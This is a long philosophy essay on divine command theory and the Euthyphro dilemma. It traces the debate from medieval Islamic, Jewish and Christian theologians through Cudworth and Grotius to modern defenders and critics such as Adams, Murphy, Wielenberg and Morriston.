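The point about Genesis is clever but not very strong, because God could have been checking that the world had turned out as he wanted. Later critics have pressed the question about praise hardest. The argument about reasons proves less than Leibniz wants. God might have a reason for commanding something that is not already a duty, just as the judges had a reason for awarding the prize to a novel that was not yet a prizewinner. But if the voluntarist holds that all goodness comes from God's will, including the goodness of whatever God's reasons appeal to, the argument looks much stronger.

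Leibniz thought that eternal truths come from God's understanding and, like God's nature, do not depend on God's will. Many religious thinkers who reject the idea that God's will makes things good have said something similar.

### Reason and revelation in Islam

Muslim theologians debated the same question eight centuries before Leibniz, apparently without drawing on Plato's dialogue. The Mu'tazila, a school that began in Basra in the eighth century, held that people can use reason to recognise some acts as good or evil before any revelation, because the acts have those qualities whether or not God has spoken about them. They made an exception for the details of prayer and fasting, which people could not work out by reasoning.

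'Abd al-Jabbar, a Mu'tazilite judge who died in 1025, developed the view most fully. According to Moral Apologetics' summary of a book by the philosopher John Hare, 'Abd al-Jabbar classed basic moral truths with sense perception and the rules of logic, as things every sane adult knows immediately. These truths include that wrongdoing, ingratitude to a benefactor, and lying for no good purpose are evil. The Mu'tazila argued that this knowledge can't come from prophets, because people who reject every prophet still have it.

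They also argued that revelation itself depends on this knowledge. A message from God is worth believing only if God doesn't lie. If lying is wrong only because God has forbidden humans to do it, then it wouldn't be wrong for God to lie. Scripture may say that God is truthful, but a God who lies could reveal a scripture that says the same. So people must be able to tell by reason that lying is evil, and that a wise God who needs nothing would have no motive for it.

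Al-Ash'ari, who died in about 935, had been a Mu'tazilite until middle age and became the school's most important critic. In *Kitab al-Luma'*, he argues that an act of ours is evil because it oversteps a limit set by someone with the right to set it. Nobody has the right to set limits for God, so nothing God does can be evil. Al-Ash'ari accepts that lying is therefore evil only because God has declared it evil, and that it would have been good if God had declared it good. He still denies that God can lie, on the grounds that lying is impossible for God, not because it would be wrong. This answers the argument about revelation only if reason can prove that God cannot lie, since relying on scripture to prove it would be circular.

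The Ash'arites were also defending God's freedom. Many Mu'tazilites had concluded that God must do what is best for his creatures. Ormsby, a historian of Islamic thought, explains that orthodox theologians found the idea of an obligation on God especially abhorrent, because it seemed to limit his omnipotence and free choice. A well-known story, probably a legend, has al-Ash'ari ask his teacher about three brothers. One dies as a believer, one as an unbeliever and one as a child. The child complains that God did not let him live to earn a higher place in paradise, and God replies that he would have grown up to be a sinner and gone to hell. When the unbeliever then calls out from hell to ask why God didn't kill him as a child too, the teacher has no answer.

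The story is a good argument against the claim that God does what is best for each person by a standard we can apply. It doesn't show that there is no such standard. A Mu'tazilite could give up the claim that God must do what is best and still think gratuitous cruelty would be evil even if God did it.

Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), the most famous of the later Ash'arites, denied that reason can establish even a duty to thank God. He argues that reason cannot show that thanking God benefits anyone. God needs nothing, so he gains nothing from our thanks. In this life, thanking him takes effort. We might hope for a reward in the next life, but without revelation we cannot know there will be one, and God might even find our thanks presumptuous. The argument assumes that a duty must rest on some benefit or harm. 'Abd al-Jabbar would not have accepted this, because for him a duty is an act a person deserves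 blame for omitting.

Al-Ghazali also tried to explain why moral truths seem self-evident if they are not. He says people call things good when they suit their own purposes, then extend the word by habit and association to cases where they have nothing to gain, much as someone who has been bitten by a snake is frightened of a speckled rope. A traveller who rescues a dying stranger with nobody watching may be imagining himself in the stranger's place, or may have come to associate rescue with praise. Al-Ghazali also argues that lying can't be evil in itself, because it is right to lie to a murderer who asks where a prophet is hiding. This example doesn't refute 'Abd al-Jabbar's self-evident principle, which is only about lying for no good purpose. The psychological explanation is a more serious challenge, and people with no religious motive now make similar arguments against moral realism.

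The dispute had practical consequences for people who never encounter a prophet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arabic and Islamic Philosophy of Religion* describes theologians asking whether a mentally sound adult who has never heard the message of Islam is accountable to God. The Mu'tazila held such a person responsible for whatever they could discover by reason. The Ash'arites disagreed, and could cite Qur'an 17:15, in which God says he does not punish until he has sent a messenger. The Maturidi school, which also became a main school of Sunni theology, took a position in between. It generally accepted that people can often tell good from evil by reason, but its members disagreed about how much this obliges anyone to do before revelation arrives.

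### Jewish duties before Sinai

Jews faced a similar problem, because in the Hebrew Bible God gives the Torah to Moses at Mount Sinai long after people have begun to sin. God punishes Cain for murdering his brother, although Genesis records no earlier law against murder.

The Babylonian Talmud discusses the question while commenting on Leviticus 18:4, where God tells the Israelites to follow his "judgments" and his "statutes". The rabbis in tractate Yoma (67b) take the judgments to be laws that ought to have been written even if they had not been, and list the prohibitions on idolatry, sexual immorality, bloodshed, theft and blasphemy. They take the statutes to be laws that invite objections, such as the bans on eating pork and on wearing cloth that mixes wool with linen. God says in effect that he has decreed these statutes and nobody has the right to question them.

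If theft ought to have been forbidden anyway, there was a reason against it that didn't depend on the Torah. It is less clear that people already had a *duty* not to steal. The rabbis might mean only that a sensible society would have had to pass a law against theft, as any society needs traffic laws once it has cars. Rabbi Nissim ben Jacob, an eleventh-century scholar in Kairouan, in present-day Tunisia, settles the ambiguity in the introduction to his guide to the Talmud. He writes that the commandments that depend on reason and the understanding of the heart have bound everyone since the day God created human beings.

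But in one rabbinic tradition, even the earliest duties came from a command. The rabbis taught that seven laws, including bans on murder and theft, apply to all the descendants of Noah. In tractate Sanhedrin (56b), Rabbi Yohanan derives them from Genesis 2:16, which begins "And the Lord God commanded the man". The rest of the verse is about fruit trees, so deriving a ban on theft from it takes some ingenuity. Someone who thought that reason alone made theft wrong would have had less need to find a command against it.

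Moses Maimonides, the most influential medieval Jewish philosopher, seems to lean toward this view too. In his code of Jewish law (Kings 8:11), he says that a gentile who keeps the seven laws because God commanded them through Moses is one of the pious of the nations and has a share in the world to come, but that one who keeps them because of his own reasoning is not one of the pious. Manuscripts differ on whether he counts such a person among the wise men of the nations. But the passage is mostly about which motive earns a religious reward. Theft could be wrong for everyone even if God rewards only those who refrain from it out of obedience.

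### Aquinas, Scotus and Ockham

Medieval Christians argued about which of the commandments God could have changed. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican, gave the answer that later became standard in Catholic teaching. He thought humans are naturally inclined towards certain goods, which reason recognises as worth pursuing. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I–II, question 94), he lists staying alive, having and raising children, knowing the truth about God, and living in society. For Aquinas, the most basic principle of natural law is to do and pursue good and to avoid evil. More specific rules follow from what these goods require. Killing is forbidden, for example, because people can't live together if they are free to kill each other.

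Aquinas still gave God a large role in morality. God created human nature, and when people use reason to work out how to live, they share in what he calls the eternal law, which is God's plan for governing the universe. That plan comes from God's wisdom, and in *De Veritate* he calls it blasphemous to say that justice depends simply on God's will, because that would mean God's will doesn't follow his wisdom. He also thought that God commands some things because they are good, while others, such as particular rituals, are good because God commands them.

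One difficulty is that God seems to break his own rules. In Genesis 22, he tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Aquinas insists that nobody, including God, can make an exception to the Ten Commandments, but he argues that Abraham would not have committed murder. Murder is *undue* killing, and God, as lord of life and death, can take any life whenever and however he likes. This preserves the rule against murder, but Isaac is just as innocent whether or not God orders his death, so it seems that God's order can turn an act that would have been murder into one that isn't.

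John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, thought this was not really an account of God making an exception. In his *Ordinatio* (book III, distinction 37), he says that a killing could be wrong if God forbids it and permissible if God doesn't, even if everything else about the act stays the same.

Duns Scotus divided the Ten Commandments into two groups. He held that natural law in the strict sense contains only what is true by virtue of its terms, or follows from such truths. If there is a God, he is by definition the greatest good, so we should love him above everything else and never hate him. God could not change this, so the commandments not to worship other gods or dishonour God's name are fixed. Scotus was less sure about the Sabbath, because nothing about the nature of God picks out one day of the week. The commandments about how to treat other people, such as those against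 killing, theft and adultery, are not necessary in the same way. Scotus says that they fit very well with natural law, but that God can set them aside.

Scotus's reason for this was God's freedom. He thought the only thing God must will is his own goodness. If it were a necessary truth that we may never kill an innocent person, God would also have to will something about creatures. Scotus also thought that people could reach their final end, which is to love God, under quite different rules for dealing with one another. That is easy to imagine with different rules about property, but it's much less obvious that a community could love God properly while torturing its children.

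William of Ockham, a Franciscan of the next generation, goes further. In his commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theological textbook, he says that God could command someone to hate him. In his view, God can do anything that does not involve a contradiction, and owes nothing to anyone. Ockham says the words "theft" and "adultery" imply that the person has a duty not to do the act. If God commanded the same outward act, it would no longer count as theft and could even earn merit. Aquinas says something similar about Isaac, but Ockham is willing to apply the idea very widely.

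Ockham saw a problem with the command to hate God. In his *Quodlibetal Questions* (III, 14), he says that loving God above all else is always virtuous, and that it includes wanting whatever God wants. Suppose that God commands Peter not to love him. If Peter obeys out of love for God, he has disobeyed, because he loves God. So God may be able to give the command, but Peter can't fulfil it in that spirit. (He could presumably still hate God for some other reason, but it is hard to see that as obedience.)

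Scholars disagree about how much of morality Ockham thought depended on God's commands. Ralph Cudworth, a hostile reader in the seventeenth century, counted him "among the first" to claim that no act is evil unless God forbids it. More recently, Thomas Osborne has defended the traditional interpretation that Ockham was a divine command theorist. But Marilyn McCord Adams argued that Ockham gives right reason a central role as a moral standard, and that his startling examples are about what God has the bare power to do, not about how morality actually works. Adams's reading fits Ockham's statement in the same *Questions* that part of moral knowledge consists of principles that are self-evident or known from experience, and that guide us without any command from a superior. But Ockham never says that these principles would still oblige us if God commanded the opposite, and the passage about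 theft suggests that they would not, which favours the traditional reading. The texts probably don't settle the question, but it is too simple to say that Ockham thought any act would be right if God commanded it.

### Grotius and the law of nature without God

In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius published *On the Law of War and Peace*, a treatise on the law between states. Catholics and Protestants were fighting each other across Europe, so a law that bound people whatever their theology would have been useful. In the introduction, Grotius derives some basic rules from the fact that humans are rational and want to live together peacefully. They should leave other people's property alone, keep their promises and compensate others for any damage they cause. He adds that these rules would hold to some degree even if there were no God, or if God took no interest in human affairs, though he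 thinks it would be the greatest wickedness to grant this.

Medieval theologians had already said similar things, though people sometimes treat this remark as the moment when natural law became secular. In the fourteenth century, Gregory of Rimini had argued that a sin would still be a sin if, impossibly, there were no God. Grotius himself was a devout Christian, and in the next paragraph he names God's free will as another source of law. He also says that we can rightly credit God with natural law, because God chose to give us the nature from which it follows. But he thinks that God can't change the law while we have this nature. Grotius later writes that God cannot make something intrinsically evil not evil, just as he cannot make two times two equal anything other than four.

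The phrase "to some degree" in this remark could mean that a great deal of morality would remain without God, or very little. Leibniz agreed that God's will doesn't make things just, but thought Grotius was wrong to separate justice from God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that people always act for what they take to be their own good, and only an afterlife can guarantee that acting justly will benefit them. This reason concerns motivation, so Leibniz could hold both that justice doesn't depend on God's will and that we need God to have sufficient reason to be just.

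### Cudworth's argument against commands

Ralph Cudworth, a Cambridge philosopher and clergyman, made the most thorough early modern case against the idea that anyone's will can make things good. He was arguing partly against Thomas Hobbes, who thought that there was no justice before a sovereign made laws, and partly against theologians who made a similar claim about God. *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality* was not published until 1731, decades after Cudworth's death in 1688.

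Cudworth's book opens with a general argument that things are what they are by nature and not by will. Even God can't make an object triangular without giving it three angles that add up to two right angles. In the same way, Cudworth says, God can't will an act to be just without giving it the nature of justice. This seems true, but it doesn't tell us what the nature of justice is. A government can't make a piece of paper legal tender without giving it the nature of legal tender, but it does that by declaring the paper legal tender. If a duty is by nature something God commands, then God can give an act that nature by commanding it.

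Cudworth has a much better argument about authority. Suppose someone passes a law that everybody must obey him. If people already have a duty to obey him, the law is pointless. If they don't, the law can't create one, because they have no duty to obey it either. So a command creates a duty only if people had a duty to obey the commander before he commanded anything. This applies to God too. If it were not already right for creatures to obey God, he could not make it right by telling them to.

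Cudworth accepts that commands can change what people ought to do, and he compares them to promises. If I promise to meet someone at noon, I ought to be there at noon, although before I promised it didn't matter where I was. Going there is now a case of keeping a promise, and keeping promises was already a duty, so my words haven't changed the moral nature of being in that place. Similarly, when God commands something that is otherwise indifferent, doing it becomes a case of obeying lawful authority. Cudworth thinks the duty to obey lawful authority belongs to natural justice and that nobody's will created it.

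Descartes worried that if truths about triangles or goodness did not depend on God's will, there would be something independent of God. Cudworth calls this worry a bugbear. He replies that it follows only that God's wisdom is independent of God's will, and "the Wisdom of God is as much God as the Will of God". He adds that wisdom is fit to guide and that a will is better for being guided. His *Treatise* is therefore not an argument for morality without God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth*, he planned to call one part of his larger philosophical project "Natural Justice and Morality founded in the Deity".

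### How a voluntarist can answer Cudworth

One reply to Cudworth is to accept that the duty to obey God doesn't come from God's commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) describes a common view on which obeying God is the one supreme obligation and every other obligation depends on what God commands. On this view, murder and theft are wrong because God has forbidden them. Anyone who holds it accepts that at least one moral truth doesn't depend on God's will. That is enough for Cudworth's main conclusion, but it doesn't support his further claim that murder is wrong by nature.

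The bolder answer is that no prior duty is necessary. Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, points out that "you ought to do what God commands" can mean that *if* God commands you to do something, then you ought to do it. This could be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any duties. The sentence can also mean that you already have a duty to obey God. The voluntarist only has to accept the conditional to explain why God's commands create duties and a stranger's don't, but Cudworth's argument depends on the existing duty.

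Cudworth can reply that the conditional must be true for some reason, and that the standing duty is the obvious one. Standing duties do sometimes explain such conditionals. Schroeder imagines a student, Rachel, whose poetry professor tells her to write every morning about whatever is on her mind. On Thursday she is thinking about Phil's smile, and she ought to write about it because she already had a duty to write about whatever she was thinking about.

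But other conditionals don't need anything like this to make them true. If Marcus goes to Milwaukee, he will be north of Chicago. That is true even while Marcus is at the South Pole and isn't north of anything, because Milwaukee is north of Chicago, and being north of Chicago just *is* being in a place that is north of Chicago. The voluntarist can similarly say that having a duty to do something just is being commanded by God to do it. On this view, God's commands don't need a prior duty to make them binding.

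Schroeder thinks Cudworth anticipated this reply. Cudworth sets aside the possibility that moral words are merely names for what someone has willed or commanded, and Richard Price, who took up his argument in the eighteenth century, explained what was wrong with that idea. If "right" meant "commanded by God", then "it is right to do what God commands" would mean only that God commands what God commands, and it clearly means more than that. This is a good objection to a claim about what the word means, but it doesn't refute a claim about what duty is. "Water is H2O" is informative too, because people can understand the word "water" without knowing any chemistry, yet water is nothing other than H2O. Robert Adams has defended a divine command theory of this kind, in which believers and atheists mean the same thing by "wrong" and the believers are right about what wrongness is.

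Cudworth's argument is also risky for atheists to use, because it threatens many secular theories just as much. Suppose a utilitarian says that whenever we ought to do something, it is because doing it will produce the most happiness. We can ask why we ought to produce the most happiness, and the utilitarian can't answer that doing so will produce the most happiness. Schroeder observes that the same problem arises for theories based on self-interest or a hypothetical contract, and for any other theory that explains every duty in a single way. If utilitarians may reply that duty simply consists in producing the most good, voluntarists may give the same kind of reply about God's commands.

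This reply may not be plausible, however. Voluntarists who are asked why we should obey God often answer that he created us or loves us, which suggests they don't think duty is just whatever God commands. Schroeder suggests building their answer into the theory, so that having a duty consists in being under a command from one's creator and saviour. This deals with Cudworth's argument equally well. But if God's love helps make his commands binding because it is good to be loving, then the goodness of love must not depend on a command.

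## Can morality depend on God without being arbitrary?

Most philosophers who defend divine command theory today accept that love would be good even if God hadn't commanded it. They think God's commands make acts obligatory or wrong, and they explain goodness in some other way. This modest version gives them a good answer to the charge that morality must be arbitrary if it depends on God. But they still have to explain why obligation needs a command when so much else in morality doesn't.

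The philosopher Philip Quinn reduced all theories that make morality depend on God to a schema. As Mark Murphy words it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evaluative status M stands in dependence relation D to divine act A. The schema covers both the theory that God's commands cause acts to be obligatory and the theory that to be good is to be something God wants. An objection to one theory may not apply to the other.

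Theories that base morality on God's will differ in how much of morality they cover. The broadest make everything that could guide action depend on God's will, even what is good for a person. Quinn's 1978 theory covered only moral statuses, such as virtue, moral goodness and obligation. Robert Adams and William Alston limited theirs to obligation and closely related statuses, such as being wrong or permissible, and Quinn eventually agreed.

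### Does God have to say anything?

The divine act might be a command or something in God's mind, such as an intention. Commands fit the image of God as a lawgiver, while intentions fit the way believers talk about doing God's will. The two usually go together, but God could intend people to do something without having told them to.

Adams thinks nobody is obligated to do what God wants unless God has commanded it. He says that a game in which one player incurs guilt for failing to guess the other's wishes is not nice, even if God is playing. He also wants room for acts that go beyond duty. If God wanted Ann to give a kidney to a stranger but did not command it, giving it would be admirable, but refusing would not be wrong.

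Murphy replies that the intention view can make the same distinction, between what God intends people to do and what God would merely prefer. He also points out that people in close relationships often have obligations that nobody has demanded of them. A man who leaves his wife to empty the dishwasher can't excuse himself by saying she never told him to help.

Murphy imagines Mary, whose community has no practice of commanding. People can tell her what they want and intend, but they can't give her an order, because her language has no way to express one. If obligations depend on commands, God can't put Mary under any obligation until her language changes. If they depend on intentions, God can tell her that he intends her to feed her neighbour. It would be strange if Mary had no moral duties just because her language lacked commands, so the case favours intentions. It also avoids Adams's complaint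 about having to guess God's will, because God has told Mary what he intends.

An intention view, however, seems to imply that nobody ever violates an obligation. A rational being doesn't intend what it knows won't happen, and God knows everything, so people would always do what God intends them to do. Defenders answer with a distinction from Aquinas, who said that God wills everyone's salvation when he considers people apart from their circumstances, but not once he takes into account that some reject him. An intention that sets circumstances aside in this way can go unfulfilled. The command view needs a similar distinction, since anyone who sincerely commands something intends the other person to do it.

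Murphy has recently proposed *divine legislation theory*, in which God makes rules instead of giving commands. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that it is a mistake to think of laws as orders. For example, the law on how to make a valid will doesn't order anyone to make one. Legislators can also bind themselves by the laws they pass, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could command himself, so the theory might allow God to have obligations. It might also explain moral rights better than commands could. Murphy says the theory is too new for anyone to have tested it properly.

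### From the meaning of "wrong" to the nature of wrongness

Adams's most important contribution concerns D, the dependence relation. Quinn held that God's will *causes* acts to be obligatory, but this has some odd results. If Ann promises to help Ben move house, her promise is itself a reason to help him. On Quinn's view, God's command is not itself a reason. It produces an obligation, much as a match produces a flame, and the obligation is the reason. Murphy objects that facts don't make a moral difference like this anywhere else in ethics. Quinn's view also leaves God without authority in the ordinary sense, because if someone has authority over me, her telling me to do something is itself a reason to do it.

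John Hare proposed a looser relation, *supervenience*, on which people's obligations can't differ unless God's commands do. This is too weak to make morality depend on God, because it would also be true if morality were independent of God and God unfailingly commanded people to follow it.

In 1973, Adams suggested that when Jews and Christians call an act wrong, part of what they mean is that it is contrary to the commands of a loving God. His evidence was that they move freely between saying that something is wrong and saying that it is against God's will. But on this view, a Christian who says that gambling is wrong and an atheist who says it isn't would not really disagree, because they would mean different things by "wrong". Many thoughtful Jews and Christians also reject this definition, and they don't seem to have misunderstood their own moral language.

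Adams abandoned this view in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* (1979). He said that everyone shares a single concept of wrongness, which describes a role. Wrongness is a property of actions. People generally oppose what they think is wrong, an action's wrongness is a reason to oppose it, and certain acts, such as torturing someone for fun, are wrong. We can know all this without knowing what the property is, just as people once knew that water was the liquid in rivers without knowing that it was H2O.

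According to Adams, theists should say that being contrary to the commands of a loving God is the property that best fills the role. This property is objective, and given Christian beliefs about God's commands, it belongs to roughly the acts that people already thought were wrong. If God also made humans able to recognise his commands, the theory helps to explain how they know right from wrong. Adams thinks that if wrongness is this property, it is so necessarily, although nobody could discover this just by thinking about the word "wrong".

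Murphy doubts that the comparison with water works. People can drink water and wash in it without knowing any chemistry. But Adams also thinks that an obligation, by definition, involves somebody making a demand. Murphy argues that only God could make a demand with the reach and importance of morality, so anyone who uses the word "obligatory" while denying that God demands anything has failed to understand it. This is close to what Anscombe thought. Adams's defenders could answer that an atheist may understand the word, knowing that obligations involve demands, but be mistaken in thinking that other people make them.

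### Goodness as likeness to God

Adams's *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) adds an account of goodness. He identifies God with the Good itself and says other things are good to the extent that they resemble God. A loving parent is good partly because God is loving. Resemblance doesn't require a command, so this theory puts God at the centre of ethics without making goodness depend on what God wills.

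An act can be bad because it fails to resemble God or because it attacks something good. Adams calls murder, rape and torture "morally horrible" because they violate human beings, who are images of God. He accepts that murder would be horrible even if God had never commanded anything, but he doesn't think it would be *wrong*.

Suppose the best thing Ann could do with her Saturday is visit a lonely neighbour. It doesn't follow that she has to, or that it would be wrong not to. Adams thinks that what we have to do, unlike what is merely best, is something somebody actually requires of us. In *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation* (1987), he starts with ordinary human relationships, which already explain a good deal about moral motivation and guilt. People who value a relationship have a reason to do what the other person asks, and when they fail to do it, they damage something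 they care about.

Human demands can't be the whole of morality, if only because entire communities have demanded wicked things. Adams argues that a social theory of obligation does better if it includes God as the most important participant in our relationships. On this view, God's demands bind us partly because God is loving and our relationship with him is valuable, and we don't need a command to value that relationship.

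### Is God good, and does he have reasons?

The objection from God's goodness develops Leibniz's question about why God would deserve praise. If being good consists in doing what God wills, then God is good only in the sense that he lives up to a standard he set for himself. A cruel but sufficiently consistent being could do the same. The objection also threatens the theory's appeal, since nobody would want to base morality on the will of a being who was good only in this sense.

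If God's commands explain only obligation, this objection has little force. God can be good by being loving, faithful and generous, and commands don't define any of these qualities. Alston adds that God has no obligations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that someone can be obligated to do something only if they could fail to do it, and an essentially good God can't fail to do what is good. So God's goodness doesn't consist in obeying anything, including his own commands.

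Brad Hooker has objected that this doesn't work for justice, because being just is a matter of doing what morality requires. Murphy answers that we can see temperance as a fine quality while still wondering whether we are obliged to be temperate, and that justice might be similar. This is less convincing for justice, because being just seems to involve giving people what we owe them. But the theory could perhaps rely on God's love alone. Even a theory that covers all of morality could say that God is good *to us*, in the sense that he wants each of us to do well and has no favourites. The objection is hardest to answer if the theory also makes what is good for us depend on God's will.

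On Adams's account, to be good is to resemble God, so "God is good" seems to say only that God resembles God. Kremers, in *Maitzen's Objection from God's Goodness*, argues that Adams, charitably read, is not committed to treating it as a tautology. Morriston raises a harder question in *What if God commanded something terrible?* (2009). Is God good because he is compassionate and just, or do compassion and justice make someone good because God has them? Morriston finds the first answer more plausible. Compassion would then make anyone good whether or not God existed, and God would be subject to a standard that doesn't depend on him.

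Alston responds that every explanation has to stop somewhere. If someone asks why compassion is good, we can stop at a general principle or at an individual who serves as the standard, and he thinks stopping at God is no more arbitrary than stopping at a principle. An individual can certainly serve as a standard, as a particular metal bar kept near Paris did for decades when its length defined the metre. But another bar would have done just as well, and theists don't think another being could have taken God's place. When they explain why not, they naturally mention his love and wisdom, which suggests that these qualities, rather than God as an individual, set the standard. Some theists avoid the problem by saying that God is identical to his own nature, though Morriston doubts that this makes sense.

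According to the arbitrariness objection, if acts are obligatory only because God commands them, nothing is obligatory before he commands it. So he could not have commanded kindness because it was obligatory, and it seems he had no reason to command kindness instead of cruelty. Morality would then be arbitrary. Secular Frontier's *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Part 6* presents this as a decisive objection to divine command theory.

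The arbitrariness objection is decisive only if obligations are the only reasons God could have. On Adams's theory, God could command kindness because it is good and forbid torture because it is horrible. Frederick Choo develops this reply in *On The Third Option to the Euthyphro Dilemma*, arguing that God has reasons for his commands, but that those reasons don't create moral obligations without the commands. The atheist group Real Atheology replied that this amounts to the second horn of the dilemma, since God's reasons are independent of his commands.

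Choo seems to be right. On the second horn, the *duty* existed before the command, and Choo denies that. God would have reasons for the command before there was a duty, just as judges can choose a novel for being funny before it is a prizewinner.

God's reasons may not settle everything. Scotus thought, for instance, that nothing about God's nature picks out one day of the week as the Sabbath. Murphy doesn't find it troubling if God has some choices of this kind, because our duties already depend on many accidents, such as who our parents are and where we live.

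But critics can use these choices to raise a different objection. When we justify a moral claim, we usually appeal to a more general one. Murder is wrong because it is an intentional harm, and intentional harm is wrong. These justifications have to stop somewhere, and critics can argue that they should stop at moral truths that could not have been otherwise. If God could just as well have chosen Tuesday, the duty to rest on the Sabbath isn't necessary, and it doesn't follow from a deeper duty either. Murphy replies that the duty still has an explanation, because God commanded it and God's commands are necessarily connected to duties. It's not clear why the explanation of a moral fact must always be another moral fact.

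### If goodness doesn't need a command, why does obligation?

These replies all assume that some things are good or bad whatever God commands. The more such things there are, the less God's commands seem needed to explain morality. Wielenberg (2022) makes this argument in *Divine Commands Are Unnecessary for Moral Obligation*, using Adams's own views about goodness and obligation.

Wielenberg imagines that his late-night drinking has damaged his marriage, and that he has solemnly promised his wife to stop. Early one evening he is in a bar with a group starting on the hard liquor. He can foresee a good chance that he will take part in a murder if he stays. On Adams's theory, he has powerful reasons to leave even if God has commanded nothing. His marriage is valuable, keeping the promise is a way of respecting it, and murder is horrible. His wife has a right to expect him to keep his word and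 to blame him if he doesn't, and he would have reason to feel guilty. Adams and C. Stephen Evans, another prominent divine command theorist, treat features like these as the marks of obligation.

A command from God would give him further reasons to leave, but he already had decisive ones. Wielenberg argues that adding more reasons could not plausibly create an obligation where there was none. The case does lack a demand, since he made a promise and nobody ordered him to do anything. But if Adams insists that an obligation must involve a literal demand, the dispute is only about how to use the word "obligation".

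Adams argues that having the most moral reason to do something doesn't by itself make it an obligation. Someone might have slightly more moral reason to keep off a lawn than to walk on it, but good reason not to worry about walking on it or feel guilty afterwards. It would be odd to call keeping off the lawn an obligation. Wielenberg can accept this, because a man who is about to break a solemn promise and risk joining in a murder has plenty of reason to worry.

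In a short reply on behalf of theistic ethics in *Mailbag*, Baggett agrees that the man has a real obligation, but doubts that obligations arise from reasons adding up and isn't sure that this one is independent of God's commands. If God has commanded everyone to keep their promises, that command applies here, but Wielenberg claims that the obligation would exist without it. Baggett adds that the best explanation of the obligation would be theistic in any case. That may be so, but a theist could say the same while rejecting divine command theory.

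Murphy reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an authority does. The philosopher Joseph Raz says that an authority's order gives people a *protected reason*, which is a reason to do something together with a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. A soldier whose sergeant orders him to stay at his post isn't supposed to weigh the order against how tired he feels. If this is how commands create obligations, anything else that gives us protected reasons should create obligations too. Promises seem to give us such reasons, since someone who has promised to meet a friend isn't supposed to reconsider because there's something good on television.

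A defender of Adams might rely less on demands and more on the weaker claim that remains from Anscombe's argument, that having an obligation means being answerable to someone. But God could hold people to account for breaking rules he didn't make, as judges do. Other people can also hold us to account. They may be less effective at it, because they often don't know what we have done, but this doesn't affect whether we are answerable to them. If someone murders a hermit and leaves no evidence, his neighbours will never be angry with him for it, but they would still be entitled to be.

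This is a more serious problem for the modest theory than arbitrariness is. Wielenberg accepts that, if God exists, his commands could create some obligations. For example, they might make it a duty to love one's neighbours with one's whole heart, which would otherwise be only admirable. On this view, God's commands are one source of obligation among several. A believer could be happy with that, but would have given up the claim that all obligations depend on God's commands.

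### Abraham, Isaac and horrendous commands

The story of Abraham and Isaac creates a puzzle for anyone who thinks that obligations come from God's commands. If God told Abraham to kill his son, Abraham apparently had to do it, yet it is wrong to kill an innocent child. Immanuel Kant argued that Abraham should have doubted the voice, because he could be certain that he ought not to kill his son but never that God was speaking. Søren Kierkegaard held that God's command was real and that killing Isaac would not have been wrong.

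Adams sides with Kant. He admires the Purka clan, who apparently changed gods when theirs demanded a human sacrifice. Quinn (2002) argues in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma* that Adams has not shown that Kant's solution is better than Kierkegaard's. Kant's answer is surely better advice for someone who hears a voice, because that person is far more likely to be ill or mistaken than God is to want a child dead. But it leaves open what would follow if the command were real.

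To avoid disputes about what the biblical story means, Morriston uses a more extreme case, in which God commands the annual sacrifice of randomly selected ten-year-olds in a ritual that causes them prolonged agony. According to divine command theory, whatever God commands is obligatory. So if God could command this ritual, it could be obligatory. But the ritual couldn't be obligatory, so the theory is false.

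The most common reply is that God could not command it, because he is essentially good. This may limit his power, since we can conceive of a being that could do everything God can and also choose to give this command. Morriston thinks theists can accept that God is as powerful as a perfectly good being can be.

Adams has a different reply, because on his theory only a *loving* God's commands create obligations. A God who demanded the ritual would not be loving, so nobody would have to obey. But obeying would not be wrong either, because an act is wrong only if it is contrary to a loving God's commands, and there would be no loving God to forbid it. Adams accepts this consequence, but adds that if there is in fact no God, then his theory is false and cruelty is still wrong. That is reasonable, just as a chemist who found no H2O in the sea should conclude that the theory that water is H2O was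 wrong, not that the sea contains no water. But Morriston's complaint is about what Adams's theory implies if it is true. Causing a child prolonged agony seems to count heavily against an act in any possible situation, regardless of who, if anyone, rules the universe.

James Rissler accepts that people should obey an abhorrent command if they can't doubt that it comes from God and can conceive that God has some good purpose, even if they can't imagine what it is. He thinks everyone else should try to stop them. Morriston responds with the story of Abe, who becomes certain that God wants him to torture children and tells his pastor and his whole church. They all believe that God is good and that his reasons are sometimes mysterious, but they tell Abe to get help. Abe knows nothing that they don't, and differs from them only because he can't stop believing that the command is God's, which is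 not a reason to think it is.

### What if God did something impossible?

Critics say that even if God could not command the ritual, the theory still implies that it would be obligatory if God did command it, and that this implication is false. Philosophers call a claim like this a *counterpossible* because it is about what would happen if something impossible were true.

On the standard account of such conditionals, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we test "if A were true, B would be true" by taking the possible situations where A is true and checking whether B is also true in those most like the actual one. If A is impossible, there are no such situations in which B could be false, so the conditional is automatically true. This view is called *vacuism*. If God could not command cruelty, vacuism makes both "if God commanded cruelty, cruelty would be obligatory" and "if God commanded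 cruelty, cruelty would be wrong" true, and we would learn nothing interesting about divine command theory from either.

Choo (2022), in *Conversational implicatures cannot save divine command theory*, reports that most defenders of the theory rely on vacuism. Morriston thinks vacuism is false because it implies that if God were evil, he would be good.

Alexander Pruss's reply doesn't depend on vacuism. In *Another Step in Divine Command Dialectics* (2009), he argues that the objection would refute every substantive theory of what makes acts obligatory. On Kant's theory, for example, acts are obligatory if the categorical imperative requires them. It could never require us to torture children, but we can ask what would follow if it did. If our intuition is that torture would still not be obligatory, the objection counts as much against Kant's theory as against divine command theory.

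Kremers, in *What if God commanded something horrible?*, finds two weaknesses in Pruss's argument. First, some philosophers, including Wielenberg, think that nobody can say what obligation consists in without using moral terms, so they can accept that the objection refutes every theory that tries. Second, Pruss admits that he doesn't explain what is wrong with the objection.

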